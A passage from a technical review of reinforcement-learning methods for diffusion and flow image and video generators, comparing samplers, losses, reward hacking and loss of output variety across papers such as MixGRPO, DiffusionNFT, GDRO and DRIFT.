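| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 22.06 | 23.90 | 24.25 |
| FLUX.1, HPS | 0.304 | 0.364 | 0.377 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text | 0.579 | 0.966 | 0.975 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval with KL penalty | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Scores from the preference predictors, which are sensitive to texture, improved the most. The final GenEval score did not improve, presumably because an object detector can still recognise objects in a slightly grainy image. The FLUX runs on PickScore also used only four or six denoising steps, and the SDE's error is largest when there are so few.

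Two other differences may have helped Flow-CPS, though. It adds more fresh noise than the SDE at the early and middle steps, so the images in a group differ more. It also uses the plain squared distance as its log-probability, without dividing by the noise variance, because training failed to converge with the division. When Wang and Yu removed the division from Flow-GRPO too, it learned faster at first but finished at about the same reward. Some of Flow-CPS's faster early learning may therefore come from removing the division rather than from cleaner images.

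Cleaner samples did not stop reward hacking. Wang and Yu acknowledge that their optimised images often contain too much detail. On GenEval, leaving out the KL penalty led to severe degradation or collapse with both samplers.

### Training with noise and generating without it

Even with a perfectly calibrated sampler, training doesn't match use, because training samples with random steps while the user's output is generated deterministically. Jiayuan Sheng and colleagues at Columbia University study this mismatch in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*.

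Before reinforcement learning, the SDE and the ODE give the same distribution of images, which depends on the network's output matching the gradient $\nabla\log p_t$ for the images that the sampler produces. Reinforcement learning rewards only the final image, so it doesn't enforce this match at the intermediate steps. Once the match is lost, the two samplers can produce different distributions, and a reward gained with one may not carry over to the other.

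The paper's theorems limit how far apart the rewards can be. In the simplest case, an "image" is a single number drawn from a bell curve around 0, and the reward is $-(x-1)^2$, so training should move the average to 1. For one standard type of diffusion, the gap in expected reward is at most about $e^{-T^2}/2$, where $T$ is the length of the noising process, which gives 0.009 at $T=2$. For general networks, the bound on the distance between the two distributions grows with the larger of $\eta$ and $\eta^2$, where $\eta=1$ is the standard amount of noise. This bound also contains constants that depend on the network, so it shows how the gap can grow with noise but doesn't give its size in a real generator.

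The experiments trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DDPO for 200 steps at three noise levels. With ImageReward as the reward, the score of deterministically sampled images rose from 0.32 to 0.84 at $\eta=1$, 0.92 at $\eta=1.2$ and 0.77 at $\eta=1.5$. With PickScore, it rose from 20.69 to 21.11, 21.17 and 21.10, respectively. A little extra noise in training can improve noise-free generation, but the PickScore differences between noise levels are small, and the largest amount of noise mostly gave no benefit over $\eta=1$.

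This does not contradict Wang and Yu, because the sampler that Sheng and colleagues use belongs to the DDIM family and, like Flow-CPS, reduces the existing noise to compensate for the noise it adds. With this sampler, adding more noise increases exploration without making the finished image grainier.

In a longer run trained on PickScore, the gap between random and deterministic sampling stayed small up to step 1,400. On ImageReward it shrank from 0.16 to 0.02. On PickScore it moved up and down between 0.09 and 0.18, although the paper describes the gaps as narrowing consistently. Then the model collapsed, and at step 1,476 the gaps jumped to 0.56 on ImageReward and 0.91 on PickScore. The random samples scored higher, so at that point the training scores were higher than those of the images a user would get.

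### Noise at a few steps, or only at the start

TempFlow-GRPO and G²RPO add noise at one denoising step at a time to isolate that step's effect on the reward. *MixGRPO* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses a window of four consecutive steps out of 25. The sampler adds noise inside the window and follows the ODE everywhere else, and training uses only those four noisy steps. The window starts at the beginning of denoising, when the layout forms, and moves one step later every 25 training iterations.

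Li and colleagues argue that early steps determine structure while late steps refine detail, so training on all of them at once produces conflicting updates. In their tests, training on a moving window of steps reached an ImageReward of 1.63, compared with 1.58 for a window fixed on the first steps and 1.51 for a randomly placed one. HPS also rose, but the moving window scored only slightly higher than the random one (0.367 against 0.365).

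The main benefit is speed. DanceGRPO trains on 14 of the 25 steps and takes 291 seconds per iteration on FLUX, while MixGRPO takes about 150. The steps after the window need no probabilities, so a faster ODE solver can cover them in fewer steps, and the quickest version takes 83 seconds. The solver can't do this before the window, because the noise added in the window would magnify its errors.

When Li and colleagues trained on HPS alone, the other scores served as independent checks:

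| Model | HPS | CLIP | PickScore | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | 0.313 | 0.388 | 0.227 | 1.09 | 3.37 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.367 | 0.349 | 0.227 | 1.14 | 3.27 |
| MixGRPO | 0.373 | 0.372 | 0.228 | 1.40 | 3.37 |

MixGRPO has a slightly higher HPS, yet its CLIP score fell less than half as much and its UnifiedReward score did not fall. This is evidence of less hacking, because the two models have nearly the same training reward. In the G²RPO paper's comparison, MixGRPO ended below DanceGRPO on both CLIP and UnifiedReward, but it had also raised HPS much more. How much damage MixGRPO does probably depends on when training stops.

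Li and colleagues do not claim that their method solves reward hacking. They attribute the problem to the limits of reward models rather than to the training algorithm, though they say that GRPO is especially prone to it late in training. They also tried Flow-CPS inside the window, but it raised ImageReward only from 1.629 to 1.645, probably because the ODE steps after the window were already removing most of the leftover noise.

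*Neighbor GRPO* (2025) does without added noise altogether and gets its variation from the starting point. As *AR-CoPO* (2026), which adapts the method to video generators, describes it, the sampler draws one central noise sample $\epsilon^*$ and surrounds it with neighbours:

$$\epsilon^{(i)}=\sqrt{1-\sigma^2}\;\epsilon^*+\sigma\,\delta^{(i)}$$

where each $\delta^{(i)}$ is a fresh Gaussian sample. The square root keeps the variance at 1, so every neighbour is a normal starting point for the generator. At $\sigma=0.3$, any two neighbours have a correlation of 0.91, and one would expect their images to be variations on a single picture.

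Each neighbour follows the ODE to a finished image, which gets a score. Since ODE steps have no usable probabilities, Neighbor GRPO constructs substitutes. At a chosen step, it measures the distance between the current model's noisy image and each neighbour's, and these distances determine the neighbours' probabilities. GRPO's update then moves the current model's path towards neighbours that scored well and away from those that scored badly.

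Ordinary GRPO already does something close to this, since a good score moves a step's predicted mean towards the sampled point. *Neighbor GRPO* reports faster convergence and better images than the SDE-based methods. But the probabilities it constructs don't describe how the generator really samples, so the usual proof that the update follows the gradient of expected reward doesn't automatically apply.

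### Learning from finished images

*DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, Tsinghua University and Stanford, replaces the policy gradient over denoising steps with the flow-matching loss used in the generator's original training. The generator now produces the training images itself, and each image's reward determines whether the network is trained towards it or away from it.

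The method first turns each reward $R$ into a number between 0 and 1:

$$r=\frac12+\frac12\,\text{clip}\Big(\frac{R-\text{mean}(R)}{Z},-1,1\Big)$$

The mean covers the images for one prompt, and $Z$ sets the scale, for example the standard deviation of all rewards. An average image gets 0.5. Training then mixes the finished image $x_0$ with new noise $x_1$ at a random $t$. The correct velocity is $v=x_1-x_0$, and the loss is

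$$L=\mathbb E\Big[r\,\|v^+-v\|^2+(1-r)\,\|v^--v\|^2\Big]$$

with

$$v^+=(1-\beta)v_{\text{old}}+\beta v_\theta,\qquad v^-=(1+\beta)v_{\text{old}}-\beta v_\theta$$

Here $v_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction of the model that generated the images, and $\beta$ is a setting unrelated to the KL weight of the same name. The two mixtures lie on opposite sides of $v_{\text{old}}$, so fitting $v^+$ to a good image moves $v_\theta$ towards that image, while fitting $v^-$ to a bad image moves $v_\theta$ away from it.

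Multiplying out the squares shows how close this is to GRPO. Apart from a constant, the loss for one sample is

$$\beta^2\|v_\theta-v_{\text{old}}\|^2-2\beta\,(2r-1)\,(v_\theta-v_{\text{old}})\cdot(v-v_{\text{old}})$$

The factor $2r-1$ is just the clipped advantage. It determines the direction and strength of the push, and the first term limits how far the network moves from the old model. For a single sample, the minimum is at

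$$v_\theta=v_{\text{old}}+\frac{2r-1}{\beta}\,(v-v_{\text{old}})$$

Suppose the correct velocity for a pixel is −1.2 and the old model predicts −1.0. With $\beta=1$, a good image with $r=0.9$ moves the prediction to −1.16, and a bad one with $r=0.1$ moves it to −0.84. A smaller $\beta$ makes the update larger. With $\beta=0.5$, the good image would move the prediction to −1.32, past the correct velocity. In practice the network averages over many images that pass through the same noisy point, and Zheng and colleagues prove that the ideal result shifts $v_{\text{old}}$ in the direction that separates good images from bad ones.

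The bad images are essential. Training only on good ones led to collapse, according to Zheng and colleagues.

DiffusionNFT needs no step probabilities, importance ratios or stored denoising paths, and it can train on images from any sampler, including fast ODE solvers. Zheng and colleagues also argue that training on the reverse steps can make a generator's predictions at different noise levels inconsistent with a single noising process, which is close to the mismatch that Sheng and colleagues analyse. DiffusionNFT avoids this problem because it trains on noised versions of finished images.

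The loss requires only finished images and their scores, so it is also easy to use in other systems. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends it to generators that predict an average velocity over a stretch of the path. *Bridging Interleaved Multi-Modal Reasoning as a Unified Decision Process* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that reasons by alternating text and images, using GRPO for the text and DiffusionNFT's loss for the images.

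*Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) reaches a similar method by a different argument. It shows that DDPO, whose policy gradient Flow-GRPO inherits, is implicitly a form of flow matching with noisy targets. In the earlier pixel example, a good score pulls the step's mean from 0.34 towards 0.56, although the difference of 0.22 is random noise that may not have affected the score. On average, such targets move the model in the right direction, but their noise increases the variance of the update and slows learning.

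The remedy is to keep the original training loss and multiply it by the advantage. In its simplest form this is

$$L=\mathbb E\Big[\hat A\,\|v_\theta(x_t,t,c)-(x_1-x_0)\|^2\Big]$$

At the first update after sampling, when $v_\theta=v_{\text{old}}$, the gradient of this simple loss points in the same direction as DiffusionNFT's for the same advantages. The two losses differ once the model changes. For an image with a negative advantage, the simple loss keeps falling as the prediction gets further from the target, so it needs a separate restraint, which DiffusionNFT's squared term builds into the loss.

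### Classifier-free guidance and the claimed speed-ups

DiffusionNFT raises Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98. The same model starts at 0.63 in the Flow-GRPO and Flow-CPS papers because they use classifier-free guidance. DiffusionNFT switches guidance off for both training and evaluation, and the untrained model follows prompts much worse without it.

The first 39 points of DiffusionNFT's improvement therefore only recover what guidance already provided, so its gain of 74 points isn't comparable to Flow-GRPO's 32. The final scores, 0.98 for DiffusionNFT and 0.95 for Flow-GRPO, are a fairer comparison. Because DiffusionNFT's model works without guidance, it also has the practical advantage of needing one prediction per denoising step instead of two.

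Zheng and colleagues report that their method is between 3 and 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO on four tasks. On GenEval it needed fewer than 1,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. Their method started from a lower score, 0.24, so the starting point doesn't inflate the speed-up. But the step counts explain only about a fivefold difference, and the rest of the 25-fold figure must come from using less compute per step or from comparing the runs at a lower score. Leaving out guidance reduces the compute per step, and in principle a GRPO method could do that too.

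*Advantage Weighted Matching* reports a speed-up of up to 34 times over Flow-GRPO on GenEval, text rendering and PickScore. This doesn't show that it is faster than DiffusionNFT, because each paper's speed-up figure is the best case from its own experiments.

Li and colleagues ran one of the few comparisons by a third party, training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards together:

| Method | HPS | PickScore | ImageReward |
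|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.307 | 0.227 | 1.163 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.331 | 0.232 | 1.457 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.313 | 0.235 | 1.494 |
| MixGRPO | 0.342 | 0.236 | 1.485 |

DiffusionNFT beats Flow-GRPO on two rewards but does clearly worse on HPS. Li and colleagues are promoting their own method, but they took the competing methods' settings from the original papers. The table suggests that DiffusionNFT's final results are competitive with those of the step-by-step methods, but not much better.

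### Reward hacking without noisy steps

DiffusionNFT trains without noisy step-by-step sampling, but it still showed reward hacking in He and colleagues' experiments for GARDO. Without a KL penalty, it reached almost the same GenEval score as GRPO in a fifth of the steps, but its HPSv3 score ended slightly lower, at 5.66 against 6.73. If noisy sampling caused reward hacking, DiffusionNFT should have largely avoided it.

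Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, report the opposite for another method that trains on finished images. Group-level direct reward optimisation (GDRO) generates 16 images per prompt before training begins and never samples again. For each image it measures how much better the trained model predicts the velocity than the original model does:

$$s_\theta(x,t)=-\beta\Big(\|v-v_\theta\|^2-\|v-v_{\text{ref}}\|^2\Big)$$

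An image with a higher $s_\theta$ has become more probable, relative to the original model. The loss converts a group's rewards into target shares with a softmax, $q_i\propto e^{R_i/\tau}$, and trains the model so that the shares computed from $s_\theta$ match these targets. It then removes the best image and repeats this for the rest. With $\tau=0.05$, rewards of 1.00, 0.95 and 0.80 give targets of 72%, 27% and 1%. Nearly equal rewards give nearly equal targets, so GDRO does not inflate trivial differences the way dividing by a small standard deviation does.

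On its own, the loss can fall while even the best image becomes less probable, as long as the probabilities of the others drop faster. Wang and colleagues saw this happen and added the ordinary flow-matching loss on the best image to prevent it.

In a comparison with GDRO on FLUX, Flow-GRPO learned to make the lettering in the text task very large and upright, which helps the program that reads it. In one case, a map turned into a giant banner and lost its details. GDRO once produced correct but slanted lettering that scored only 0.50.

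Twenty-one people then judged 20 sets of images, choosing the best of four in each set:

| Model and text score | Chosen for prompt match | Chosen for quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX, 0.58 | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| GDRO, 0.87 | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO, 0.87 | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, 0.95 | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| Tie between the trained models | 13.8% | 7.1% |

People judged the trained models tied on text accuracy 83% of the time. The rise in text score from 0.87 to 0.95 therefore made little difference that they could see, and it came with a large loss of quality. GDRO and the earlier Flow-GRPO model have the same text score, so the difference in quality between them is evidence of less hacking, not just less training.

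GDRO also trained faster, reaching this score in 30 GPU hours, compared with 60 for Flow-GRPO, and a GenEval score of 0.85 in 68 hours, compared with 250. Generating the stored images, about 314,000 for the text task, is extra work, but several runs can share them.

Wang and colleagues also propose a corrected score that combines the reward $r$ with $\hat u$, the average of UnifiedReward's ratings for prompt match, coherence and style:

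$$r_{\text{corrected}}=r\,(\hat u-3)+0.2$$

On the text task, the corrected score is 0.449 for the original model, 0.548 for Flow-GRPO's earlier checkpoint, 0.481 for its later one, and 0.570 for GDRO. (GDRO's published ratings give 0.565, which is still the highest.) This ranking depends on subtracting 3 from $\hat u$, which turns a 4% drop between the original model and the later Flow-GRPO checkpoint into a drop of nearly a third. With a plain product of $r$ and $\hat u$, that later checkpoint would rank first. For GenEval, Wang and colleagues leave out prompt match because it rises as hacking gets worse. The corrected score reasonably summarises what the human judges saw, but it is weak evidence by itself.

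GDRO's protection is also weaker on GenEval. At a GenEval score of 0.85, UnifiedReward's style rating fell by 0.07 with GDRO and by 0.12 with Flow-GRPO, so GDRO's loss was still more than half of Flow-GRPO's.

Part of the protection may come from training on stored images from the original FLUX. If giant lettering is rare among them, training has few examples of it to reinforce. Flow-GRPO generates new images as it learns, so once the lettering starts to grow, each round produces still larger examples. Wang and colleagues accept that the lack of new samples may limit GDRO on rewards that require more exploration.

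GDRO uses no noisy sampling, but its results still depend on $\beta$, which controls how strongly training holds the model near the original. On the text task, lowering $\beta$ from 12 to 6 brought the reward close to 0.85 by about step 100, but the corrected score soon dropped sharply as the images degraded. On GenEval, 6 worked better than 12, and training collapsed at 4.

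## Is loss of variety a fault of the reward or of the objective?

When Liu and colleagues ran Flow-GRPO on PickScore without a KL penalty, the outputs collapsed to one style. Researchers offer two explanations for why training makes a generator lose variety.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the loss of variety to the reward model. They argue that every reward model favours certain styles and that training pulls the generator towards them. In their example, the generator responds to a prompt for minimalism with an oily, over-rendered picture, which HPS scores highly though a person would mark it down. Adding the word "realistic" to the prompt given to HPS lowers the score. On this account, correcting the score should preserve variety without changing the training method.

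*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss of variety to the objective. Maximising the expected reward puts all the probability on the best-scoring output, even when the reward is accurate. A better reward model would change which output scores best, but all the probability would still go to that one output.

### Three acceptable styles

Suppose a watercolour, a photograph or a pencil drawing would suit a prompt equally well, and the original model produces each a third of the time. The reward model scores them 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71. If $w$ is the share of pencil drawings, the expected reward is $0.70+0.01w$. This is highest at $w=1$, so without a penalty, the model with the highest expected reward produces only pencil drawings.

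With a KL penalty, each style's share at the optimum is its original share times $e^{R/\beta}$, rescaled so that the shares add up to 1. At $\beta=0.01$, pencil's odds against either other style rise by a factor of $e^{0.01/0.01}\approx2.72$, so its share is 2.72/4.72, or 58%.

| $\beta$ | Watercolour | Photograph | Pencil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 30% | 30% | 39% |
| 0.01 | 21% | 21% | 58% |
| 0.001 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | over 99.9% |

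These figures use raw scores, but GRPO divides score differences by the group's standard deviation. If the standard deviation is about 0.05, because images within each style also vary in quality, the gap of 0.01 becomes 0.2. At $\beta=0.04$ the odds of pencil rise by a factor of $e^{5}\approx148$, and pencil's share becomes 99% instead of 39%.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe how the shares change during training. In their simplified model, the share $w_k$ of style $k$ follows

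$$\frac{dw_k}{dt}=w_k\,(\bar r_k-\bar r)$$

where $\bar r_k$ is the style's average reward and $\bar r$ the average over all styles. The solution is $w_k(t)\propto w_k(0)\,e^{\bar r_k t}$, so a smaller gap delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. It also has the same form as the penalised optimum with $\beta=1/t$, which would make early stopping equivalent to a KL penalty. Flow-GRPO's experiments found that they weren't equivalent, so the model leaves out something that matters in real training.

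A style that has become rare is also hard to recover. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* points out that the usual KL penalty acts only on images that the current model generates. If watercolours make up 0.1% of the output, only about one in 42 groups of 24 images will contain a watercolour.

The example fits both accounts. If people like the three styles equally, the extra 0.01 is an error in the reward, as Chen and colleagues would expect. If people slightly prefer pencil, the score is right and the objective causes the collapse. If the scores are equal, every mixture earns the same expected reward, so the unpenalised objective neither favours one style nor preserves the original mixture.

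### Measures of variety

The most direct way to measure variety is to compare images generated from the same prompt with different seeds. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* generates 40 images for each of 40 prompts and averages the squared distance between every pair for the same prompt, using DreamSim, an image-comparison network trained to match human judgements of similarity. This average doesn't show how the images are grouped, so forty images in two tight clusters can have the same average as forty moderately different ones. Malformed images also raise the average.

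The Vendi score estimates the number of distinct kinds of image in a set. It starts from a matrix of similarities between all the images, divides the matrix's eigenvalues by their sum to get shares $p_i$, and computes

$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

If 20 images are identical watercolours and 20 are identical photographs with nothing in common with the watercolours, the score is 2. If the split is 36 to 4, the score is 1.38. The score also depends on the number of images and on the network that compares them, and a broken image counts as a new kind.

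The Vendi score also depends on which images are in the set. It can't exceed the number of images, yet *Beyond the Dirac Delta* reports scores up to 83 with 40 images per prompt, so the calculation must combine images from different prompts. Given 40 unrelated prompts, a model that generated the same image for every seed of a prompt could still score 40.

Recall measures how many of the original model's images have a close match in the trained model's output. It falls when the model loses styles, but also when training removes the original model's mistakes, and it does not rise when the model gains good new styles.

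Chen and colleagues built DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts that name the attribute they want, such as an elderly woman with arched eyebrows, a Rococo painting, three boats or dim lighting. It has four measures:

- **Identity** is the average similarity between faces, so lower is better.
- **Style** is the share of a collection of real paintings that the generated images match, relative to the share that a separate set of real paintings matches.
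- **Layout** measures how little the objects' positions overlap between images for the same prompt.
- **Tone** adds up the spread in brightness, contrast and saturation.

Only the layout measure compares images made from the same prompt. A generator that made the same image from every seed but followed every prompt could score well on the other three. The layout measure can also report variation when only the number of objects has changed. If one image has three sandwiches and another has the same three in the same places plus two more, their dispersion is 0.4. The tone measure doesn't check whether the dark images are the ones whose prompts asked for darkness.

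The two teams are therefore partly studying different failures. If a generator produces a glossy photograph when asked for Rococo, an accurate reward would give it a low score, so failures on DivGenBench tend to suggest a fault in the reward. Near-identical outputs for an open-ended prompt could each deserve a high score, so the objective could produce them even with an accurate reward.

### Correcting the reward's direction

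Chen and colleagues' method, D²-Align, changes the HPS score itself. HPS compares an image's embedding (the vector that represents it) with the prompt's embedding $e$. D²-Align learns one vector $b$ for all prompts and replaces $e$ with

$$\tilde e=e_-+\omega\,(e_+-e_-)$$

where $e_+$ and $e_-$ are $e+b$ and $e-b$, each rescaled to length 1, and $\omega=1.5$. Ignoring the rescaling, this gives $e+2b$. The corrected score is then roughly the old score plus a bonus for images that point in the direction of $b$.

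The method first freezes the generator and trains $b$ for 3,000 steps. It then freezes $b$ and trains the generator for 20 steps, using the reward's gradient instead of GRPO. All the runs below started from FLUX.1-dev and used HPS as the reward.

| Model | HPS | GenEval | Identity (lower is better) | Style | Layout | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
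| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| DanceGRPO with corrected reward | 0.319 | 0.641 | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 |

The last row is the best evidence for the reward explanation, because Chen and colleagues kept DanceGRPO's training procedure and changed only the reward. All four measures improved and were slightly better than the original model's. But HPS rose by only 0.009, compared with 0.051 for ordinary DanceGRPO. The experiment doesn't include an ordinary run stopped at an HPS of 0.319, which might also have kept most of its variety.

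The D²-Align paper includes a closer comparison. Flow-GRPO trained on HPS and CLIP together also reached an HPS of 0.343, but with a style score of 0.133 and a tone score of 0.316. D²-Align had much better style and tone scores at the same HPS, though it used a different reward, a different training method and 20 steps instead of 300.

It is also unclear whether $b$ corrects a bias. Chen and colleagues say that it suppresses inflated scores, but they train it to raise the scores of the frozen generator's images. It may therefore point towards the original model's usual look and partly keep the trained model close to it, as a reference model does. But that alone wouldn't easily explain why style coverage rose above FLUX's own level.

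### Rewarding rare images

DiverseGRPO keeps the quality score unchanged and adds a bonus for unusual images. It measures DreamSim distances between all the images for a prompt, then groups them by spectral clustering, which links similar images and splits the set where the links are weak. Each image in a cluster of $n_k$ images, out of $N$ in total, gets a bonus of $\sqrt{N/n_k}$. If 24 images form clusters of 16, 6 and 2, the bonuses are 1.22, 2.00 and 3.46.

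This changes where training ends. In the three-style example, with the paper's weight of 0.7 on the bonus, the shares settle at about 34% for pencil and 33% for each of the other two, if the clusters match the styles. But a malformed image in a cluster of its own could earn the largest bonus. With the printed formula, the bonus would also outweigh any likely difference in PickScore, which the paper rescales to around 0.88. The trained model's PickScore still matched the baseline's, so the code may scale the two terms differently from the formula.

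DiverseGRPO also penalises early drift more heavily. In a test where images shared the start of their denoising path and then separated, the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity. The usual KL penalty is weakest at those steps, so DiverseGRPO removes the penalty's division by the noise variance. It penalises the squared distance from the reference model's mean for the first four steps and applies no penalty afterwards.

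| Generator and training reward | DreamSim variety, Flow-GRPO | DreamSim variety, DiverseGRPO | PickScore, Flow-GRPO | PickScore, DiverseGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.881 | 0.884 |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 0.138 | 0.158 | 0.875 | 0.878 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv3 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.845 | 0.846 |

Variety rose by 14% to 19% at nearly equal PickScores. In a separate ablation, the early penalty helped by itself, and adding the bonus helped further. But the Flow-GRPO baseline had no KL penalty, because the researchers found that the penalty slowed training too much for a fair comparison, so the results don't show whether DiverseGRPO improves on a well-tuned KL penalty.

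### DRIFT's three changes

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* proposes DRIFT, which changes which images the update uses. It generates twice as many images as it needs and keeps the half that look most alike. With 16 images per prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.5, training on the eight most similar gave higher variety than training on all 16 (0.582 against 0.468, measured with DreamSim) and a higher reward (0.730 against 0.536).

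It seems odd that training on similar images preserves variety. The researchers say that the selection removes extreme rewards, which would otherwise narrow the model's output too quickly. Another possible reason is that if every selected image is a watercolour, the update compares good watercolours with bad ones, so it doesn't shift probability from watercolour to pencil. Generating the extra images makes training 28% slower.

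DRIFT also adds noise to the prompt's embedding during training, with the most noise at the early denoising steps. This raised the variety measures by 3% to 15% at matched reward. Adding the same noise only when generating the final images had no noticeable effect.

The third change is a bonus for each image's average distance from the others in its group. Liu and colleagues present it as potential-based reward shaping, a technique that rewards progress between states without changing which policy is best. With $d$ as the diversity of an image, each denoising step earns $\gamma d(x_{t-1})-d(x_t)$, where $\gamma$ discounts later values. Over $T$ steps the intermediate terms cancel, leaving

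$$R_{\text{int}}=\gamma^T d(x_0)$$

if the starting noise has zero diversity. They offer a proof that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but by their own account that policy produces only the best-scoring image, so preserving it would preserve the collapse. The proof also fails at the last step, because the leftover term differs between finished images. If an unusual image scores 0.70 and earns a bonus of 0.02, it beats a common one that scores 0.71 with no bonus. DRIFT probably helps because the bonus does change the objective.

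The DRIFT experiments compare several methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore as the reward. Plain GRPO reduces variety, as measured by DreamSim, and the recovery column shows how much of that loss each method avoided.

| Method | Reward, rescaled | DreamSim variety | Loss recovered | Recall | Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.173 | 0.647 | – | 1.00 | 72.7 |
| GRPO | 0.735 | 0.376 | 0% | 0.07 | 36.2 |
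| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.741 | 0.401 | 9% | 0.08 | 39.1 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.859 | 0.440 | 23% | 0.13 | 42.6 |
| GARDO | 0.854 | 0.444 | 25% | 0.14 | 43.1 |
| DRIFT | 0.913 | 0.469 | 34% | 0.17 | 44.0 |

DRIFT scores best on every measure among the trained models, but most of the original variety is still missing. Its bonus uses DreamSim, so the other measures are a fairer test. On those it recovers less, with 11% of the lost recall and 21% of the lost Vendi score. The KL baseline is weak because its $\beta$ of 0.001 is a tenth of what Flow-GRPO used for PickScore. Surprisingly, plain GRPO ends with a lower reward than the other four trained models in the table, even though it optimises only the reward. Better exploration may explain this, or the baselines may have needed more training or tuning.

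### Do people notice the difference?

DRIFT and DiverseGRPO base their main comparisons on automatic scores, while Chen and colleagues asked people. Twenty evaluators looked at 80 sets of images from five models and chose the model whose images best reflected the requested diversity without repetition. For tone, they chose D²-Align 34% of the time, the original FLUX 27%, DanceGRPO 10% and Flow-GRPO 8%. For style, they chose D²-Align 37% of the time, FLUX 18% and Flow-GRPO 9%. In a separate test of image quality on 100 prompts, evaluators chose D²-Align as best overall 48% of the time.

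People can therefore see the loss of variety when they look for it, and D²-Align's variety didn't make them like its images less. But the diversity test used prompts that asked for different things, so votes for variety partly reflected how well the images followed instructions. The test doesn't show whether someone who gets four pictures from one prompt would want them to differ by 20% more on DreamSim.

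How much variety a generator should keep probably depends on its use. A designer looking for ideas needs four different pictures, while someone who wants one illustration may care only about the best. Even then, giving every user the same face is a problem that no single user sees. Restoring all of the original variety isn't the right goal, since some of it consisted of mistakes.

### A test that could separate the explanations

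None of the three teams trained on a reward known to be accurate, which is hard to build when the goal is to match human taste. Researchers could avoid this problem with a constructed task. They could define the true values of a watercolour, a photograph and a pencil drawing as 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71, and use a reliable style classifier to assign exactly those rewards. They would then train without a KL penalty or diversity bonus and count the styles across seeds.

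If pencil took over, that would show that the objective alone can cause collapse, because the reward contains no error. If all three styles survived a long run, the objective's effect would be too weak to matter in practice, and the biases of real reward models would be the more likely cause. The experiment would also need control runs with all three scores at 0.70. If these collapsed onto different styles in different repeats, that would suggest random drift during training, which neither a more accurate reward nor a smaller gap in scores would fix.

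## Do remedies found on images carry over to video?

Most remedies described so far come from experiments on image generators. They are harder to test on video because sampling takes far more compute and training has to improve appearance, motion and the match to the prompt together. Some rewards also rise when less happens on screen, a failure that images can't have.

According to the *LongCat-Video Technical Report*, Meituan's 13.6-billion-parameter generator takes 341.5 seconds on one H800 processor to make a 93-frame clip at 480p with 50 denoising steps. GRPO training used only 16 steps, which should take about 110 seconds per clip. Each update used 256 clips, four for each of 64 prompts, so sampling took roughly eight processor-hours per update, or nearly 4,000 for all 500 updates. The true figure is higher because training also included 720p clips. For Geo-Align, Li and colleagues used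 64 A800 processors for about 130 hours to make 140 updates to a model of only 1.3 billion parameters.

Generating video takes a lot of compute, which encourages small groups. LongCat-Video compares four clips per prompt, while Flow-GRPO compared 24 images. If scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation estimated from four scores is typically off by about 40%, compared with 15% for 24. Dividing by the group's standard deviation is therefore riskier on video, so LongCat-Video divides by the largest group standard deviation in the batch instead.

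### DanceGRPO on two video generators

Xue and colleagues applied DanceGRPO to HunyuanVideo, which generates video from text, and SkyReels-I2V, which animates a given image. They had difficulty finding a usable reward model. VideoScore gave unstable scores, and VisionReward-Video was inaccurate on many of the 29 properties it rates. They chose VideoAlign but used only its visual and motion scores, because its prompt-match score was also unstable. For SkyReels-I2V they used only the motion score, since the input image largely determines what the video looks like.

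DanceGRPO reports that on HunyuanVideo the visual score rose from 4.51 to 7.03 (56%) and the motion score from 1.37 to 3.85 (181%). On SkyReels, it reports a 91% gain in motion. These percentages depend on the scale's zero point, which is arbitrary for a score learned from comparisons. If every motion score were 10 points higher, the 181% gain would become 22%. Training also maximised these same rewards, so the gains mainly show that the optimisation worked.

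The human evaluation is better evidence. For each generator, artists compared videos made from 200 prompts before and after training, and preferred the trained versions. However, VideoAlign's motion score rates how realistic the movement is, and the paper does not separately measure how much movement there is.

Xue and colleagues also found that training the video model on single images alone gave poor results on video, so they trained it on clips of 480 × 480 pixels.

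### When only a few steps are noisy

MixGRPO saves computation on images by adding noise at only a few denoising steps and training on those. *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (Xue, Fu et al., 2026) reports that MixGRPO's reward tends to collapse on video when few steps are noisy. The paper gives no training curve and doesn't specify how few steps is too few, so the claim is hard to assess on its own.

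*Flash-GRPO* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, gives a fuller explanation. They trained the video generator Wan2.1 with noise at a single step per video. A simple version was unstable and never performed as well as training on many steps, for which they identify two causes.

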